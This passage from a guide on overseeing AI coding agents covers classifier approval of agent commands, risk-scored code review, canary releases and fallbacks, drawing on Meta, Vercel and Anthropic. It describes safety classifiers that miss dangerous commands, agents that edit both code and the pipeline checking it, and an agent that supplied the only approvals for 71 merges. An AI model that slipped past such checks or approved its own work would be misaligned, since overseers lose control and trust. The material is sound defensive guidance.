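Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the kind of task, and don't consider the two figures contradictory. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since Ji and colleagues tested it in the spring. Even so, a company should expect the miss rate to depend heavily on how its developers write requests. In the August experiment, auto mode missed 11% of the obviously dangerous commands, and several times that share when the danger lay in an unclear instruction.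 A classifier will have difficulty identifying which environment or records a task concerns if the developers can't say.

### Keep a person for production infrastructure

Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and advises users to review those actions themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto, a customer that makes software for small businesses, who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks every call by hand when a session involves live cloud systems. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These accounts come from Anthropic's own marketing and don't measure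 how much harm the companies avoided, but the practices they describe follow the same division into refuse, allow and ask.

The advice makes sense if the prompts are rare and go to someone who knows the system, even though people in an experiment missed more than 86% of dangerous commands. Neither the August experiment nor Yan's tested experienced engineers on a handful of prompts about their own production database, so we can only assume they would do much better. The company can improve its chances of catching a dangerous command by starting production work in a fresh session, since the testers were most attentive early on. It can also leave the classifier running, because an explicit "ask" rule still produces a prompt in auto mode.

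This kind of review takes little time when few actions need it. If ten of the invented company's 4,000 daily actions touch production, an engineer could spend two minutes on each instead of ten seconds. That would take 20 minutes a day, about 3% of the time needed to review every action for ten seconds.

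## Decide which finished changes need human review

A reviewer has to judge the agent's finished work as a whole. The invented company's reviewers can properly check only about 60 of its 100 daily changes, so they will fall behind or start to skim if every change needs a person's approval.

### Review fewer changes more carefully

Suppose the company can sort its changes by risk before anyone reads them. The safest 40 each day are faulty 0.2% of the time and the other 60 are faulty 2% of the time, which makes 0.08 + 1.2 = 1.28 faulty changes a day. A hurried review of all 100 catches 20% of the faults and lets through 1.02 a day. If the reviewers skip the safest 40 and check the other 60 carefully, they might catch half of the faults in those 60. They would then let through 0.6 faults a day from the changes they checked and 0.08 from those they skipped, or 0.68 in total. At $10,000 per fault,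 this saves the company about $3,400 a day compared with the hurried review.

The saving depends on reviewers catching more faults when they have more time, but the improvement can be small. The skipped changes contain so few faults that the advantage remains as long as careful review catches more than 21.3% of the faults, which is only slightly above the rate for hurried review.

The score might also sort changes no better than chance. In that case, 1.28% of the changes in each group would be faulty, and the company would let through 0.90 faults a day. That is still fewer than 1.02, but careful reviewers would then have to catch at least a third of the faults they see to justify skipping the other changes.

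There is some evidence that people review better when they have less to review. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository with more than 400 pull requests a week. Reviewers used to approve over half of them without comment. A language model now sorts them by risk, and software approves the low-risk ones. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. On high-risk changes, the share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But the share of high-risk changes that reviewers waved through barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%, and raising a concern does not always mean catching a fault. Vercel also has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells the agent that approves the low-risk changes.

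### Turn signals into a score and choose the cut

A risk score combines facts that software can collect before anyone reads the code. The company could start with points:

| Signal | Condition | Points |
|---|---|---|
| System importance | Every customer depends on the system | 3 |
| Files touched | Someone repaired a fault in one of them in the past 90 days | 2 |
| Size | More than 200 changed lines | 2 |
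| Test coverage | No test runs the changed lines | 2 |
| Author history | A recent change from the same source needed a rollback | 1 |

The points are guesses until the company checks them against its records. It can score last year's changes, group them by total score and count how many in each group needed a rollback or an urgent repair. If changes with five points fail no more often than changes with two, the weights are wrong.

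For an agent, the useful history is the record of the model and the type of task, not the record of the developer who started the session. A new model should start with no record. Stark, describing automatic approval at the software company Ona, treats switching AI models as a material change to the approval policy.

A company can set the threshold for human review by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of the faults it would catch. Suppose a careful review takes half an hour, at $60 an hour, and catches half of the faults, each of which would cost $10,000 if missed. The $30 review is then worth the money if the change's chance of being faulty is above 30 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 0.6%. The riskier 60 changes are well above this threshold and the safest 40 are well below it. If there are too many changes above the threshold to review, the company needs more reviewers or fewer changes.

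At a fault rate of 0.2%, the safe group produces one fault every 12 or 13 days, so a month of records is too little to tell a good score from a mediocre one. The company can begin by labelling changes without acting on the labels, as Vercel did while it spent about three weeks adjusting its classifier. Labelling cost Vercel about five cents per pull request.

### Send some categories to a person whatever their score

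The 0.6% threshold applies only if every fault costs the same. If a fault in the payment code would cost $200,000, review is worthwhile once the probability of a fault reaches 0.03%, and no company with 100 changes a day can estimate a probability that small. It is simpler to have a person review every change that affects payments, access rights or data migrations (moving stored records into a new structure).

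Fixed rules should pick out these changes wherever possible. Vercel's classifier reads the edits, title and description, and is supposed to mark changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure as high risk. It catches 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes, so it misses some. Vercel therefore also requires human review for a list of protected file paths and marks any pull request with 100 or more changed files as high risk.

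By default, the classifier marks a change as low risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code, which seems questionable. A model may not recognise evidence of an unfamiliar kind of danger, so a company new to classifying changes this way should probably send unclear cases to a person.

Human reviewers can miss faults. During Vercel's experiment, only one rollback involved an incident. The classifier had marked that change as high risk, and a human reviewer had approved it. A person also reviewed Moonwell's faulty price change.

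Changes that mix application code with infrastructure (here, the files that control how the software is built, tested and installed) belong on the list for human review. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, drawn from the AIDev and MOSAIC-3M datasets. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests were mixed. They paired mixed changes with application-only changes from the same agent that were similar in size, language, location in the project and use of tests.

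Across 687 matched pairs in AIDev, the median time to merge was 16.6 hours for mixed changes and 3.5 hours for the others, a gap of 13.13 hours. The median difference within a pair was only 0.84 hours, so a typical mixed change waited a little longer and some waited much longer. There was no significant delay across the 80 pairs in MOSAIC-3M. The study presents its results as causal, but matching can adjust only for recorded differences.

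The lack of review is more worrying than the delays. Of the agents' mixed changes, 43.1% in AIDev and 56.2% in MOSAIC-3M merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author, compared with 19.0% of people's mixed changes in MOSAIC-3M. Half of the unreviewed agent changes merged within about 31 minutes. The developer who ran the agent may have read the code without leaving a record, and the study doesn't measure how many of these changes later failed. But most of these changes edited the pipeline that builds and tests the code, so the same agent could alter both the code and the checks on it. A script can detect mixed changes from file paths alone, then require a reviewer or ask the author to submit the infrastructure part separately.

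### How Meta sorts its changes

Meta has the largest published system of this kind. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which approves and merges some changes, which Meta calls diffs, without waiting for a reviewer. Over one year, the number of significant lines per human-merged diff rose by 105.9%, and the number of diffs per developer rose by 51%. Multiplied together, these increases would mean about three times as much code per developer. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth in diffs to agents. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

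A diff passes through these stages, and failing one generally sends it to a person:

1. RADAR identifies the source. Scripts that make a fixed, mechanical edit need approval only once, for the script itself. Anything a language model wrote goes through the later stages diff by diff.
2. The source has to qualify. Meta's agent tool RACER works from standing instructions called runbooks, for jobs such as removing unused code. A runbook needs 60 days without a production incident, few reverts and rejections, and enough merged diffs to judge it by. It also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 diffs. Human authors need a suitable role and a link to an on-call team.
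3. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under financial-reporting law and anything that already requires an additional review.
4. The Diff Risk Score has to be below a threshold.
5. A language model reads the edits. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and place every edit in a safe category, such as adding tests or reformatting. A single sign of risk is enough to fail.
6. Approved diffs from automated sources wait for a set delay before they merge, during which a person can still reject them.

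A diff by a human author can also pass at an intermediate level, which lets the author merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. Stricter checks determine whether the diff can skip the later review too.

The Diff Risk Score is more elaborate than a table of points. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues explain in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* that Meta trained a language model on its own past diffs, each labeled 1 if it had led to an incident and 0 if it had not. A new diff's score is the probability that the model assigns to the label 1. Meta first used such scores during code freezes, when it normally holds back changes. Mockus describes screening methods that let low-risk diffs through a freeze and stopped only the riskiest.

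In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the 10% of diffs with the highest risk scores catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged diff is then 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. But the score misses the other 40% of harmful diffs, so RADAR doesn't rely on it alone.

Meta states its thresholds as percentiles. At P50, the safest half of all diffs pass. The default is P5 for human authors and P20 for most AI sources, while runbooks with a good record get P50. A percentile makes it easy to predict how many diffs will pass, but it does not measure how risky they are. If agents' code got worse overall and Meta recalculated the percentiles, half of the diffs would still pass at P50. A company that uses percentiles should therefore also track how often the changes it lets through fail.

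### Meta's results

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs, at up to 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 of them. The diffs it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other diffs and a fiftieth of the production incident rate.

These ratios mostly show that Meta is good at picking safe diffs. At the invented company, the safest 40 changes fail a tenth as often as the rest before any review. Judging the automatic review itself would require comparing diffs of equal risk with and without a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues do add that experts examined every incident, and they seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

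Vercel came closer to the right comparison by looking at low-risk changes with and without review. It reverted none of the 671 that skipped review and two of the 513 (0.39%) that were reviewed anyway. Authors chose which changes to have reviewed, so the groups may differ, and with so few reverts, the true revert rates could differ substantially in either direction. Still, the result gives no sign that reviewing these changes prevented many problems.

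Meta also reports loosening its Diff Risk Score threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs. The rate can exceed 50% because earlier stages have already removed many risky diffs, and one part of the company effectively skips the score for automated sources. Adams and colleagues don't give the approval rate from before the change, so the size of the effect is unknown. They conclude that safety remained stable, but the published totals can't confirm this because they don't separate reverts and incidents before the change from those after it. A company that loosens its own threshold should count reverts and incidents separately for the diffs that only the new threshold admits, since any extra harm will come from them.

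The time saved is also unclear. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. DX's *What are code reviews even for* takes the figure to mean 3.3 times as fast, a cut of about 70%. If it instead means that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer than RADAR's, the cut would be about 77%. Meta doesn't give the time in hours for either group. It also reports a clearer figure, a 35% cut in the median time that diffs spend waiting for and undergoing review.

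Other figures do come in hours:

| Company | What it measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, early 2021 | Time in review | Median of a few hours; up to a day for the slowest quarter |
| Assembled | Median wait for a first review | 3.5 hours before it adopted coding agents, over 16 afterwards |
| Ona | Median wait for a first approval | 2 hours 49 minutes before automatic approval |
| Vercel | Median time to merge | 2.3 hours with review, 0.5 without |
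| Vercel | Average time to merge, all changes | 29 hours before automatic approval, 10.9 afterwards |

The oldest figures come from Meta (2022), which found that engineers' satisfaction depended on the slowest quarter of reviews. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) is the source of the figures for Assembled, a software company, and also reports that its engineers were opening more pull requests but merging only slightly more. At Vercel, the median unreviewed change starts less than two hours earlier than the median reviewed one, but for the slowest tenth of each group the difference is about 58 hours.

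### Let authors review their own changes

Meta has also tried an arrangement between automatic approval and a colleague's review. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, which helps developers review changes they made with an agent. It infers the change's purpose from the developer's conversation with the agent, then has a model describe the finished code without seeing that conversation. ARCTIC scores the difference between the two as "drift", from 0 to 100. Another tool, Spotlight, identifies the parts of the code that most need attention. If drift is low and Spotlight finds nothing, the developer can declare the change correct and merge it without a colleague's approval beforehand.

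Meta introduced self-review in stages in spring 2026, to teams that volunteered. By late spring, 78 authors a week were completing a self-review, and 76% of the changes they vouched for merged by the faster route. Meta has attributed no defects to self-reviewed changes, but it reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes.

Maddila and colleagues consider this acceptable for an early version. They don't say how many changes the rate covers, and with so few authors it may be based on only a few reverts. Even so, these changes did worse than average, although changes that had passed a quality screen should have done better, as RADAR's did.

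A clean result from Spotlight or Meta's existing AI reviewer is weak evidence that a change is correct. On 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem, Spotlight flagged that something needed a comment in 58%, and one of its top five findings pointed to the right place in only about 10%. Meta's existing reviewer, which also appears to be part of RADAR's review stage, flagged a problem in 24% and pointed to the right place in 3%. This supports the view that RADAR's low incident rate comes mainly from how diffs are selected.

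The drift score may be more useful because it reminds authors of what they asked for. Authors who saw it reduced drift between versions by 5.76 points more than those who didn't. However, authors chose for themselves whether to use the interface that displayed it, and the result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Self-review therefore looks reasonable for changes that would otherwise get no review, but the evidence doesn't yet justify using it in place of a colleague's review on the riskier 60.

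### Add a second reviewer to the riskiest changes

Paraspatki and colleagues ran a randomised trial on the riskiest 5% of Meta's diffs. For about half of 15,794 diffs, the system assigned an extra reviewer who knew the code, and it warned the diff's author if they tried to merge without that reviewer's approval. The author could override the warning by giving a reason.

Reviewers left 6% more comments on these diffs, and authors abandoned 13% more of them. The number that ended up below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while the time from publication to merging grew by only 0.45%. Random assignment makes it likely that the extra review caused these differences. But the trial did not measure incidents, and authors could avoid the extra reviewer by reworking a diff until its score fell, so some diffs may have received lower scores without the code becoming safer.

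According to press reports, after its retail outages in March 2026, Amazon required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes and began a 90-day reset in which two people had to review changes to about 335 systems.

If Amazon is right that only one of the outages involved AI and none involved AI-written code, a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes would have covered at most one of them. Such a rule is also hard to sustain when most changes involve AI, because senior engineers end up reviewing everything in a hurry, which the company was trying to avoid. The rule for the 335 systems is better targeted because it depends on what a fault could damage, regardless of who wrote the code. The reports were written at the start of the reset, which was due to end in June, so they contain no results.

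Any two-person rule also needs a record of who made the decision. At a fintech startup, an agent submitted the only approvals for 71 merges. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) found no record of who decided to approve them, so it is unclear whether the technical lead made those decisions or left them to the agent.

The invented company can calculate whether a second reviewer is worth the money. Suppose its ten riskiest changes contain 0.5 faults a day, and the first reviewer catches half of them. The remaining faults cost $2,500 a day and a second review of all ten changes costs $300 a day, so the second reviewer has to catch at least 12% of what the first one missed. Someone who knows the system and looks for different problems could probably do that, but a colleague who approves changes because the first reviewer did would not.

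## Release generated code to users in stages

Even careful reviewers at the invented company catch only about half of the faults in the changes they read, so some faulty changes will reach production. To expose fewer users to them, the team merges each change switched off and tries it where it can't affect customers. The team then turns it on for 1% of users, then 10%, then 50% and finally everyone, and switches it off if the measurements get worse.

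### Keep the old behaviour behind a flag

LaunchDarkly's *Ship AI-built code with AgentControl or CodeControl* advises teams to put every AI-generated change that touches production behind a feature flag. LaunchDarkly sells feature flags, but it is right that without a flag, a team can't easily return to the old code while the system is running.

For the discount field, the flag is a condition in the checkout code that chooses between the new page and the old one. The old page should be the default, so that customers get it if the software can't reach the service that stores the flags. The software should choose by user rather than by page load, because a customer whose discount field appears and disappears between clicks will think the site is broken. It should also draw a new random group for each change, so that the same 1,000 people aren't always the first to encounter faults.

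An agent can write the feature flag together with the feature, but the flag can turn off only the code behind it. Suppose the feature adds a discount field to a page, and the agent also rewrites the function that adds up an order, which both versions of the page call. Switching the flag off would remove the discount field but leave the rewritten function in use. Running the existing tests with the flag off catches many such changes.

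Flags also accumulate. If half of the company's 100 daily changes added a flag and nobody removed any, the code would contain 1,000 flags after 20 working days, each with two versions of the code behind it to maintain. The team should set a removal date when it creates a flag. An agent can remove the flag, but this deletes the old behaviour, so the agent should wait until all users have had the new code for a while.

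A feature flag doesn't suit some changes, such as a new version of the programming language. The team can use a canary release for these instead.

### Try the change on copied traffic or on staff

The safest first test is to send a copy of each real request to the new code and discard its reply, while customers still get replies from the old code. When handling these copies, the new code must not charge cards, send emails or write to the live database.

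Copied traffic works especially well for checking behaviour that should stay the same. Orders without a discount should have identical totals in both versions, so a single mismatch is enough to stop the release, without any statistics. Copied traffic also suits changes that can't be released to only 1% of users. Moonwell, for example, couldn't easily have given its faulty new price to only a few borrowers, because they all share one price for each asset. But it could have run the new code on live data and compared the result with the market price.

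Copied traffic is less useful for testing a new feature, because no customer has used the discount field yet and the old code has no result to compare. Staff can try it instead. They are a small and unusual group of customers, with recent computers and a good idea of how the page should work, so a day without problems among staff is only a reason to start the 1% stage.

### Write the stopping rule first

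Before any customer gets the change, the team should write down what it will measure, how long each stage will last and which result will stop the release. If these rules aren't set in advance, someone who wants to ship can usually explain away a bad result. LaunchDarkly's examples of measures are error rate, response time and the share of visitors who buy something. In LaunchDarkly, teams can set a threshold and a response for each measure, so that software can stop the release without waiting for a person.

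The list of measures should be short. If a team watches 20 unrelated measures and tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The rule also needs a minimum number of requests, because a canary shows no errors if it gets no traffic or its measurements never arrive.

A language model could also decide whether a release goes ahead. Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, propose giving an agent this job in steps. At first, the agent may roll back a canary by itself only if the canary has at most 20% of traffic. It may extend a release to more users only after it has earned more trust. That order makes sense, because an unnecessary rollback delays one change, while extending a release without justification exposes more people to a fault. Their evidence is thin, though, because the results come partly from simulation.

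Their sample code also has a flaw. It asks the model for a recommendation first and, if the model's confidence is low, sends the decision to a person before checking whether the canary has broken a fixed limit. A clearly failing canary would therefore keep running until somebody answered, just because the model was unsure. The code should check the fixed limits first, without relying on the model.

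### How long a canary has to run

Suppose each of the invented company's 100,000 users makes ten requests an hour, and 0.1% of requests fail even when nothing is wrong. At 1% of users, the canary gets 10,000 requests an hour and about ten of them fail. The team wants to know how long it must wait before it can distinguish a real rise from chance. A standard approximation gives the number of requests that each group needs, in the canary and in an equally large group that still has the old version:

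n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ is the higher rate the team wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test reports a difference in 5% of cases where there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real rise to p₂ in 80% of cases.

A canary finds a broken page much sooner than one that fails only slightly more often than before. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, n is about 23,500, which takes two hours and 21 minutes. For a rise to 5%, n is about 160, which takes roughly a minute. The formula is crude for such a small sample, but the team would see about eight failures where it would expect none, so the rise would still be obvious.

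The team could shorten the wait by comparing the canary with all the remaining users instead of an equal group. The canary would then need about 15,700 requests, which would take a little over an hour and a half. But the canary's servers have just started, and new servers are often slower for a while, so the new version could seem slower than it is. Many engineers prefer to start some servers with the old version at the same time and compare the canary with those.

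If the company waits half an hour at each stage, it can detect smaller problems as the release grows:

| Stage | Users | Requests in half an hour | Error rate the test would probably detect | Loss if the change is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.37% | $25 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.16% | $250 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 250,000 | 0.13% | $1,250 |

These percentages work only with many users. A company with 1,000 users would have ten in a 1% canary and would need almost ten days to detect a doubling of errors. It would do better to start with staff and a handful of friendly customers, then go straight to 50%, where detecting the same increase would take less than five hours.

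### Why checking repeatedly causes false alarms

Most people watch the graph while a canary release runs, and software can test the numbers every minute. Each check is another chance for a healthy change to show a "significant" difference by luck. With one check at the end, 5% of healthy changes show such a difference, but with ten evenly spaced checks, about 19% do at some point.

Half of these differences make the new version look better, so they don't stop its release. At each stage, the invented company would still stop two or three of its 99 healthy changes a day if it checked each change once, and nine or ten if it checked ten times. Engineers who investigate that many false alarms will soon start overriding them.

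The simplest correction is to require stronger evidence at each check. If the team checks ten times and requires significance at 0.5% each time, the overall rate of false alarms stays below 5%. But the test then needs about 40,000 requests to detect the doubling, so the canary has to run for four hours. Sequential tests, which are designed for repeated checking, need fewer requests and are worth using if the release software offers them.

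A team can also use one rule that stops the release immediately if requests from five different users fail within one minute, and a second that compares the error rates once, at the end of the stage. At 1% of users, a healthy release gets about 167 requests a minute and would trigger the first rule about once in a million minutes. If 5% of requests were failing, the first rule would catch the fault in the first minute about 92% of the time. The five-user threshold has to rise at later stages, because a healthy release to 10% of users produces between one and two errors a minute.

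### What a faulty change costs after staging

Without stages, a faulty change costs the invented company $10,000. If the team finds the fault at the end of half an hour at 1%, it costs $25. The canary won't find every fault, however. Suppose it catches 80% of them, a figure that depends on the kinds of fault and has nothing to do with the 80% power of the statistical test. The average loss per faulty change is then

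$25 + 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,025

The faults that the canary misses account for $2,000 of this, so making the canary smaller or faster would save almost nothing. Running it for two and a half hours instead of half an hour would add $100 to the cost of each faulty change, but would recover that money if it caught one more fault in a hundred. The greater drawback is that every healthy change would also wait two hours longer.

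More stages help as long as they catch what earlier stages missed. If the 10% stage catches half of what the first one missed, the average falls to $25 + 0.2 × $250 + 0.1 × $10,000, or $1,075. If the 50% stage then catches a fifth of the rest, the average falls by only $75, to $1,000. That stage is more useful for finding load problems, since a service that works with 10,000 users may fail with 50,000.

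LaunchDarkly suggests starting at 5% to 10% of traffic. At the invented company, a plan that skipped the 1% stage and still caught 90% of faults at 10% would cost $250 + 0.1 × $10,000, or $1,250 per faulty change. The 1% stage therefore saves $175 on average. It saves much more when a fault is severe. If the new checkout charged every customer twice, and each double charge cost $50 in refunds and support, the fault would cost $50,000 at 1% and $500,000 at 10%, all the money the company has in the bank.

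The 80% is an assumption, and the company should replace it with a figure from its own records. For each faulty change, it can record the stage at which the fault was found and whether a measure or a customer's complaint revealed it.

### Faults that a canary misses

Slow damage to data produces no errors. The discount code might charge the customer the right amount but save the full price in the order record, and nobody would notice until the accounts failed to add up at the end of the month, after the stage had ended. A check that compares stored totals with actual payments could find the fault in the first half hour.

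The first group of users may not include rare cases. If a fault affects one customer in a thousand, a random group of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no affected customers. Some code, such as the code for yearly renewals, runs only on certain dates. A team can search its records for customers with unusual settings and add some of them to the first group. It can test date-dependent code by setting the clock forward.

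Security holes also leave the error rate unchanged, because nothing fails until an attacker finds one. The share of users who get the new code is a poor guide to the damage a hole could do. An attacker who opened about 100 accounts could expect one of them to get the new code, and if the hole gave access to other people's orders, the attacker could use that account to read everyone's orders. Changes to access rights therefore still need the human review they would get without a canary.

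Shared databases weaken the comparison between groups. If the new code runs a query that locks a table, the old version slows down equally, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem. The stopping rule should therefore also include absolute limits, such as a maximum response time for the whole site. The old code must also be able to read whatever the new code writes, since both run throughout the release. Engineers usually do this by adding a new column, filling it while both versions run, and deleting the old column only when nothing uses it.

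### Configuration that reaches everyone at once

Many systems release code in stages but send data and settings everywhere at once. Two of the largest outages of 2025 happened this way. Coding agents didn't cause either outage, but an agent that edits settings could cause the same kind of failure.

Google released the code that caused its June outage region by region, starting two weeks before the outage. According to its incident report, the staged release did not catch the fault because the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none arrived during the release. When one came on June 12 and spread worldwide, every region already had the faulty code. Google concluded that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging.

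Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar failure on November 18, 2025. According to its post-mortem, engineers changed a database's permissions, which caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query builds a file for Cloudflare's bot-detection software, and Cloudflare sends a new copy to its whole network every few minutes. The duplicate rows doubled the file's size, which exceeded the software's limit and crashed it. Traffic began to fail at about 11:20 UTC, and most of it flowed normally again by 14:30.

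Cloudflare had rolled out the database change gradually, so for a while some copies of the file were good and others were bad, depending on which part of the database had produced them. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. Releasing a change to one part of a system in stages can make a fault harder to recognise if another part that depends on it updates everywhere at once.

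Settings can also be released in stages, and the stages can be short. Testing a file on 1% of the servers for a minute or so is enough to reveal whether it crashes every server that loads it, and would hardly delay even Cloudflare's defences against new attacks. Software should also reject a file with blank fields or an implausible size before any server loads it.

Feature flags are settings as well. LaunchDarkly states that switching configurations takes effect in milliseconds. A company can therefore turn off a bad change quickly, but an agent with a credential for the flag service could move a change from 0% to 100% of users in a single request. The company should withhold that credential from the agent and let the release software change the percentages.

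### AI use, batch size and stability

Surveys suggest that many teams have sped up their coding more than they have improved their ability to release code safely. RedMonk (2025) reports that in the 2025 DORA survey, heavier AI use went with higher throughput (the amount of work delivered), whereas a year earlier it had gone with lower throughput. Heavier use still went with more instability, meaning more releases that fail or need urgent repair. cusy's *DORA Report 2025* attributes this to teams adjusting to the speed while their underlying systems can't yet handle it safely.

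DORA's estimate compares people with the same traits, environment and processes, which rules out some other explanations. But respondents report their own AI use and release stability, and people who adopt AI early may also tolerate more failures. The survey therefore can't prove that AI use causes the instability.

In DORA's previous survey, every 25% increase in AI adoption predicted a 1.5% drop in throughput and a 7.2% drop in stability. One possible cause is the size of each release. *AI Impact Brief*, which gives these figures, quotes Laura Tacho's view that the risk comes from larger batches and not from "garbage code". More recent data from two companies that sell engineering analytics fits this. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that developers with AI assistants merged 98% more pull requests while their organisations' delivery stayed flat. DX's *AI in engineering*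 reports that by the second quarter of 2026, AI had written more than half of merged code, and concerns were growing about pull request size and failure rates.

If faults depend only on the amount of code, one change of 1,000 lines has as many faults as ten changes of 100 lines. But when errors rise after the larger change, the team has to search 1,000 lines instead of 100, and switching the change off also withdraws the 900 lines that worked.

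The invented company would face this problem if it used canary releases alone. Three half-hour stages take 90 minutes, so an eight-hour day allows about five releases, each with 20 changes. The chance that a release contains at least one faulty change is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, and each rollback would remove about 19 good changes along with the faulty one. With feature flags, each change can go through the stages separately. About 19 changes would be in progress at any moment, which software could monitor but people could not.

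### Very large generated changes

In 2026 agents also began to produce changes that are hard to put behind a feature flag. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists several rewrites of entire programs within a few months, including X's web app and Shopify's mobile apps. The developers of Bun and of GitHub's Copilot checked and released their rewrites in quite different ways.

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had about 64 copies of Claude translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in the translation succeeding.

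Sumner started with three of the 1,448 files. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the edits, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner read a lot of the code himself but mostly checked whether the reviewers were doing their job. When a mistake recurred, he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

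The strongest check on the rewrite was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language of the program they test, so they could run on both versions. They make more than a million individual comparisons on each main operating system. Sumner merged the rewrite on May 14, 11 days after he started, once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none were being skipped. A translation is easier to check than a new feature because the old program defines the right answers. A team without such a test suite could not copy this method safely.

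Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. In one, the translation had put a necessary step inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users get, so only a test of that version could have caught the error. In another, an agent had left a placeholder of 64 where the original used 2,048. This reduced the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects had. By early July, Bun's developers had fixed all 19 regressions, along with 128 bugs from the old version. These counts include only what people had found by then, before Bun had made a regular release of the new version.

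After the merge, Sumner was ready to commit to the rewrite but not to release it. Claude Code began using the new version on June 17. Claude Code then started 10% faster on Linux, and otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison confirmed the switch by finding the new version number and the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. Other users could install a canary version with one command. Prisma, which runs customers' apps on its servers, first tested the canary on problems it had had with the old version, including memory leaks and database connections that didn't recover after a pause. The canary passed, and Prisma launched a public beta on it.

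This release was staged by particular groups of users rather than random percentages. The first stage covered the very large number of computers that run Claude Code, but it was a narrow test because Claude Code is a single program and probably never uses some parts of Bun. For example, a year of Claude Code sessions might not have revealed the regression in the debugging check, which affected a tool that reloads pages as web developers edit them.

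Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, doubts that the rewrite was complete. Bun had rarely gone a month without a release, but by July 27, more than ten weeks after the merge, it still had no regular release of the Rust version. One would expect such a delay from a developer who separates merging from releasing. Lockwood's count of open pull requests from Bun's bot is more worrying. It rose from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days, about 67 a day, which suggests that the agents were proposing changes much faster than anyone could deal with them.

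GitHub rewrote the Copilot runtime, the harness that runs Copilot's sessions, tools and model calls, in Rust one piece at a time. Agents wrote most of the 800,000 new lines. According to Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that it took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. An interface between Rust and the original language let old and new code run together, so GitHub could keep shipping releases throughout.

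If those pull requests contained all of the new code, they averaged about 6,250 lines, far more than a person can review closely. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no human read all of the code. But when a release went wrong, the team could start by searching the parts it had just replaced, whereas Bun's developers had a million new lines to consider. Sumner had rejected gradual replacement because it requires temporary code to connect the two languages, which developers may never delete. His version took 11 days to merge, compared with 14.5 weeks for the gradual migration.

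GitHub also let developers choose whether to run the new runtime as a separate program or inside their app's own process. In GitHub's benchmarks, the separate program was three to six times as fast as the old runtime, and the in-process version was six to 21 times as fast. In early October, the in-process version was still available only to developers who opted in. That seems sensible, because a crash inside an app's own process can bring down the whole app, while a separate program can crash and restart on its own.

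## Prepare the fallback and test recovery

Staged release limits how many users meet a faulty change, but somebody still has to get the system working again. How long that takes depends largely on what the team prepared beforehand. A fallback is the safer behaviour that a system switches to when it hits a limit or fails a check, and the right one depends on what has failed:

| What has failed | Fallback | What the team needs beforehand |
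|---|---|---|
| The agent is stuck or blocked | Stop, hand the task to a person or run a fixed script | A record of the unfinished work |
| An edit | Restore a checkpoint or revert the commit | Snapshots that cover shell commands |
| A release | Switch off the flag or return to the previous version | Old code that can still read the current data |
| Stored data | Restore a backup | A copy that the agent's credentials can't reach |
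| The agent itself, after a bad update | Disable it across the organisation | A central switch and a list of its recent changes |

### Stop or rewind a stuck agent

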